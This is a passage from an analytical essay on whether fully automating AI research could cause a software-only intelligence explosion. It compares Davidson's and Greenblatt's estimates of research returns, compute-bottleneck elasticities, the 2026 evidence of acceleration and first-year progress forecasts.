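Part of the apparent disagreement is about definitions. One commenter thought Davidson's probability was about half of Greenblatt's, and so was surprised that Davidson was urging Greenblatt to be more confident. Davidson explained that he had been discussing only whether r exceeds 1 when AI systems first fully automate AI research. He thought the explosion might not last long even if r did exceed 1 at that point. Greenblatt's definition also requires the 500-fold gain in effective compute.

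As a rough calculation, suppose that r is 1.2 at full automation and falls evenly to zero over ten orders of magnitude of software improvement, near the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16. Then r would reach 1 a sixth of the way through, when software had improved about 50-fold. Progress would accelerate until that point and then slow, well before a 500-fold gain.

For progress to keep accelerating through a 500-fold gain, r would have to start at about 1.37 or higher. Under Davidson's distribution, the probability of that is 44%, compared with 58% for r above 1. It falls to 31% if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away and rises to 50% if the limit is 16 orders of magnitude away. These figures leave out gains that arrive after progress has begun to slow.

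If returns fall only near the limit, as Greenblatt expects, and the limit is far away, almost any r above 1 is enough to pass 500-fold. The probability then stays close to 58%, about the same as Greenblatt's 60%.

The distance to the limit is very uncertain. In a LessWrong comment under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a co-author agreed that the uncertainty is much greater than was assumed in the simulations. He wrote that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

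### Davidson's changing probabilities

In an older appendix, Davidson gave a 50% chance to a singularity driven only by efficiency gains, with estimates of r from 1 to 1.6. Including better capabilities raised his guess for r to about 3 and his probability to about 85%, which he then lowered to 65% for other reasons. The commenter who quoted these figures in the thread had heard that Davidson was by then closer to 25%, but later added "Or maybe not?" after seeing Davidson's other comments. That secondhand figure may refer to an explosion that lasts, which Davidson considers less likely than r exceeding 1.

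In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues gave their 50% estimate for the software loop and described r as "around 1, and possibly slightly higher". In August, Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least initially. The March note already cites the median of 1.2 and the range from 0.4 to 3.6 for r, so the increase does not come from a new estimate of r.

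## Whether limited compute stops the acceleration, and what follows if it does

Greenblatt's formula and Davidson and Houlden's model both use the Cobb-Douglas form, in which doubling labour helps by the same proportion however much labour there already is. This form implies that a company with fixed compute could speed up its research without limit by adding researchers. The main objection to a software-only singularity is that limited compute would cap the speed-up. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a million extra researchers with no machines to run experiments on would mostly wait. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most AI researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint.

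### How low the ceiling is

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The standard formula with a constant elasticity, known as CES, is:

research input = (p × C^ρ + (1 − p) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is compute and L is labour, both set to 1 at their starting levels, and p is the compute share. The elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, with an elasticity of 1. When ρ is negative, each input limits how much the other can contribute. In that case, if labour grows without limit while compute stays at 1, L^ρ approaches zero and research input can never exceed p^(1/ρ).

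The table uses Greenblatt's p of 0.4 and shows how many times research input grows.

| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 6.25 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 3.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 4.0 | 63 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the results are all within a factor of two of each other, but with unlimited labour, the ceilings at −1 and −0.2 differ by a factor of about 40. Data from companies that have only employed humans are therefore weak evidence about which row is right.

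Acceleration also ends well before research speed reaches the ceiling. Labour's weight in the formula starts at 0.6 and falls as labour grows, and the labour-only returns fall with it. Acceleration stops when those returns drop to 1. If they start at 1.8, Greenblatt's figure after he adopted Davidson's conversion, that happens when labour has grown 3-fold at ρ = −1, 9-fold at −0.5 and 243-fold at −0.2. Greenblatt expects full automation to multiply labour about 350-fold initially, which exceeds all three. Even at −0.2, research would then go about 14 times faster than before but would not speed up further. Neither Greenblatt nor Davidson made this calculation, and it assumes that better software does not allow more experiments on the same compute.

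### What AI companies buy

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years between 2014 and 2024. They got two estimates that support opposite conclusions.

Their first version treats raw compute as the input. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If compute and labour were hard to substitute for each other, companies would have spent a growing share of their budgets on people to keep labour from becoming the bottleneck. They did not, and the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which would make a singularity easier than Cobb-Douglas implies.

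The second version counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company can run. Frontier models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, and companies spent a larger share on compute to keep up, as they would if nothing could replace these experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.30 once doubts about the data are included. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, so the estimate is most naturally read as a value near zero, where extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

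Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second version. They argue that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the answer. But they shifted their own views only modestly, and the data justify that caution. They had one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of possible frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

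The method also assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently. One commenter guessed that extra researchers were worth about nine times more to Anthropic, relative to extra chips, than its spending implied. Whitfill and Wu replied with 2024 figures for OpenAI of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Those figures still leave a three- to fourfold gap if the commenter's other guesses are unchanged.

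Anson Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, used compute's share of research spending, about 0.67, as its weight in research. Combined with OpenAI's growth in staff and compute, and training efficiency improving about 3x a year, this gives labour-only returns of about 0.3. Greenblatt's inputs give 0.79 at the same rate of progress. Davidson's conversion to research labour would double the 0.3 to about 0.6, still well below the threshold. If spending is a better guide to compute's importance than researchers' guesses, a singularity could therefore fail to happen even with an elasticity of 1.

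### Getting more from the same machines

Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. In Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, the imagined automated company can train a model roughly as capable as GPT-4 in a week on 100 H100 chips.

Whitfill and Wu's second version rules out this gain. Better algorithms raise the effective size of the frontier model and of the experiments by the same factor, so a company can't run more near-frontier experiments than before. But the company could stop working at the frontier. One suggestion in the discussion of the imagined company was to design algorithms for training runs about a thousand times smaller, which would set the company back a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. If research went 20 times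 faster, the company would make up that progress in about eleven weeks.

Extrapolating from small runs is another way to save compute. If results from runs a thousandth of the frontier size hold at full size, the compute for one full-sized experiment is enough for a thousand small ones. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate raises the pace of research without changing whether it accelerates. To change that, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. This is harder when algorithms show their full value only in large runs, as the Transformer did in Epoch AI's comparison.

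AI systems might also choose their experiments better. In the CES formula, learning twice as much from the same experimental compute has the same effect as doubling the compute, so at ρ = −1 it raises the ceiling from 2.5 to 5. Continued gains would raise it further.

A commenter on Greenblatt's later work doubted that newly automated researchers would choose experiments any better than people do. The commenter argued that research taste comes almost entirely from experience with similar experiments, which requires compute. But the commenter allowed that AI systems might develop taste better than human teams, because they could see the full record of every experiment, while people lose some of that information when they pass it on.

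In the essay with Eli Lifland, Greenblatt gives a broader reply by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp has 4,000 staff and a year. SlowCorp has a week and 800 staff, none better than NormalCorp's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has 50 years and 200,000 staff, all of them world-class. Greenblatt thinks NormalCorp would achieve at least ten times as much as SlowCorp, and he sees no reason why AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp should be much smaller. His best guess for that advantage is about 20x.

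Greenblatt and Lifland consider the objection that research may be like growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water ruins the crop but a hundred times as much barely helps. They answer that the compute available for AI research grew by more than seven orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2025, so research is not confined to a narrow range of compute. This is a fair point against a bottleneck in raw compute, but a weaker one against a bottleneck in frontier experiments, because frontier models were tiny in 2012 and a laboratory could do many runs near that size.

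### What faster progress in 2026 reveals

AI now does much of the research, so recent progress gives some evidence about whether limited compute stops the acceleration. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of Anthropic in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

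Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling from extra labour rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which more labour makes little difference unless compute speeds up too. It does not rule out compute becoming a bottleneck later, which he had always found more plausible. The CES formula supports him on both points. Doubling research input through labour alone takes about 3.2 times the labour under Cobb-Douglas, 3.4 times at ρ = −0.2 and 6 times at ρ = −1. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how much effective labour AI had added, to within a factor of two.

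It is also unclear how much of the speed-up came from labour. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. In a version of Greenblatt's formula with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, allowing for that extra compute reduces AI's share to less than half. The share matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as before and plausibly due to AI rather than to compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that the company appears to have crossed it.

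Even an exact figure for the speed-up would not be enough to calculate r, because r compares research output with research input and the pace of progress is only the output. If labour and experiment compute also grew much faster in 2026, r could have stayed the same or fallen. Developers can also improve capabilities by using more compute for training, which is not software progress. To estimate r, someone would have to remove the gains from extra training compute, convert the rest into doublings of software and divide by the doublings of cumulative research input.

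Davidson reasons that if AI did not supply much extra labour, the faster progress must have come from research becoming more productive, which means a higher r. He thinks both contributed, but mostly the extra AI labour. In November 2026, his overall view was that the evidence favoured acceleration but "still could go either way".

### A growth model far from its data

Every calculation so far relies on a model economists designed for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill object that the debate applies it to inputs that would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model has no hard limit on parallel work, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

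They also point out that most versions treat better AI as a larger number of researchers, although the usual idea of an intelligence explosion is that AI becomes smarter. This could bias the result in either direction. Smarter researchers might make discoveries that no number of ordinary ones could. But intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r if intelligence were the right measure.

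Ho and Whitfill would rather see experiments than further modelling. One proposal is to randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much they discover. That would directly test how well labour can substitute for compute, but only within the range of budgets tested.

### How much progress in the first year

Forecasts of total progress depend on these uncertainties and on the size of the initial jump. Greenblatt's median forecast is that effective compute will grow by six orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation, which is about five years of progress at the recent rate. He assumes that automation arrives around 2029 and that the company pushes ahead as fast as it can.

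He gets the initial jump by comparing two workforces. An AI company might have 3,000 researchers, worth about 600 of the best. With a sixth of its compute, it could instead run about 15,000 copies of an AI as good as the best, each working at 60 times human speed. That speed combines longer hours (3x), faster thinking (5x), better coordination (2x) and savings from using quicker models where they suffice (2x). With a parallelisation penalty of 0.55, labour grows by:

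(15,000 ÷ 600)^0.55 × 60 ≈ 350

Greenblatt then gives labour a weight of 0.5, a little below his usual 0.6, because he expects returns to worsen as labour grows. The square root of 350 is about 19, close to his median of 15x.

| | Greenblatt | Davidson and Houlden |
|---|---|---|
| Compute during the year | Grows 3.5x | Fixed |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | About 15x | 2x to 32x, median 8x |
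| Room for software to improve | Median of 12 orders of magnitude | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude |
| Progress in the first year | Median of 6 orders of magnitude, quartiles 2.5 and 12 | About 60% chance of more than 3, about 20% chance of more than 10 |

Davidson and Houlden state their results in years of progress, which the table converts to orders of magnitude at their rate of one per year. Greenblatt's forecast is higher, but only about half an order of magnitude of the difference comes directly from compute growth. The rest comes from a larger initial jump and different views about how progress continues afterward.

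Greenblatt's median forecast could come true without progress accelerating all year. He puts recent progress at 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, of which compute supplies about 0.5. Reaching six orders of magnitude in a year would take software progress averaging roughly eight times its recent rate, which is slower than the 15x he starts with. Medians do not combine exactly, and he expects progress to speed up before it slows, but the size of the initial jump still matters at least as much to his forecast as whether r exceeds 1.

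A strong compute bottleneck would also shrink that initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes an elasticity of 1 (ρ = 0). If ρ were instead −1, and labour and compute had equal weights, adding labour could at most double the pace of research, which is the bottom of their range.

### Faster progress without a singularity

In 2026 Greenblatt argued that full automation would probably speed up AI progress a great deal even if r were below 1, because it would add far more labour than companies have ever been able to hire. He estimated that human labour has contributed little to recent growth in research. He counted a year's hiring as equivalent to making everyone only about 1.3x faster, revised down from 1.6x in his original calculation, while compute grew 4x.

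Davidson and Houlden's model shows how long such a boost lasts. Suppose r stays at 0.7, compute is fixed, and software progress starts at eight times its pre-automation rate, their median. Each doubling of software then takes about 9% longer than the last. Software doubles between 15 and 16 times in the first year, which is nearly four years of progress at the pre-automation rate, and at the end of the year it is still improving twice as fast as it did before automation. Since they attribute half of recent AI progress to software, the first year's software gains amount to about two years of overall AI progress.

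Greenblatt's own parameter guesses give about 2.5 years of progress in the first year. This figure includes a reduction he made to the initial jump, because slightly weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. In the AI Futures Project's model, a trajectory that just misses a singularity produces a little over two years of progress in the same period.

One commenter argued that there might be no speed-up at all, because language models learn deep skills only when a developer trains the next version. On this view, fast reasoning would not help with research that requires learning many new things in sequence. Greenblatt replied that this sounded like AI that had automated perhaps 98% of the research rather than all of it. The commenter disagreed, saying that such systems could eventually do everything, but not quickly.

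With fixed compute and r below 1, the boost fades. If compute keeps growing, part of it lasts, because new chips now supply researchers as well as experiments. Davidson derived the size of this effect from the Cobb-Douglas form, in which software's growth rate is a sum:

g(software) = labour-only returns × g(labour) + contribution of experiment compute

After automation, labour grows for two reasons: software improves, and new compute runs more and better AI researchers. Substituting both into the equation and collecting the software terms on one side gives:

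g(software) = (labour-only returns × g(labour from new compute) + contribution of experiment compute) ÷ (1 − labour-only returns)

The feedback loop therefore multiplies growth by 1 ÷ (1 − labour-only returns). With returns of 0.7, one doubling of software leads to another 0.7 of a doubling, then 0.49 and so on, for a total of about 3.3 doublings. With returns of 0.5 the multiplier is 2, and with 0.9 it is 10. At 1 the sum has no limit, so this is again the threshold for a singularity. These multipliers apply in the long run, and growth takes longer to reach them the closer returns are to 1.

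The feedback loop only multiplies growth that starts with compute, so its effect disappears in the long run if compute stops growing. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson assumes steady compute growth and combines the feedback multiplier with the faster growth of the automated workforce. With his quick best guesses, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress, overall progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3). Greenblatt cautions that compute may be growing more slowly by the time automation arrives, in which case the same multiplier would apply to a lower starting rate.

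Growing compute could also restore acceleration through economic feedback. In a 2026 working paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy in which automated research raises output and the extra output funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation spreads quickly enough. However, this acceleration would depend on investment across the economy and would not come from software alone.
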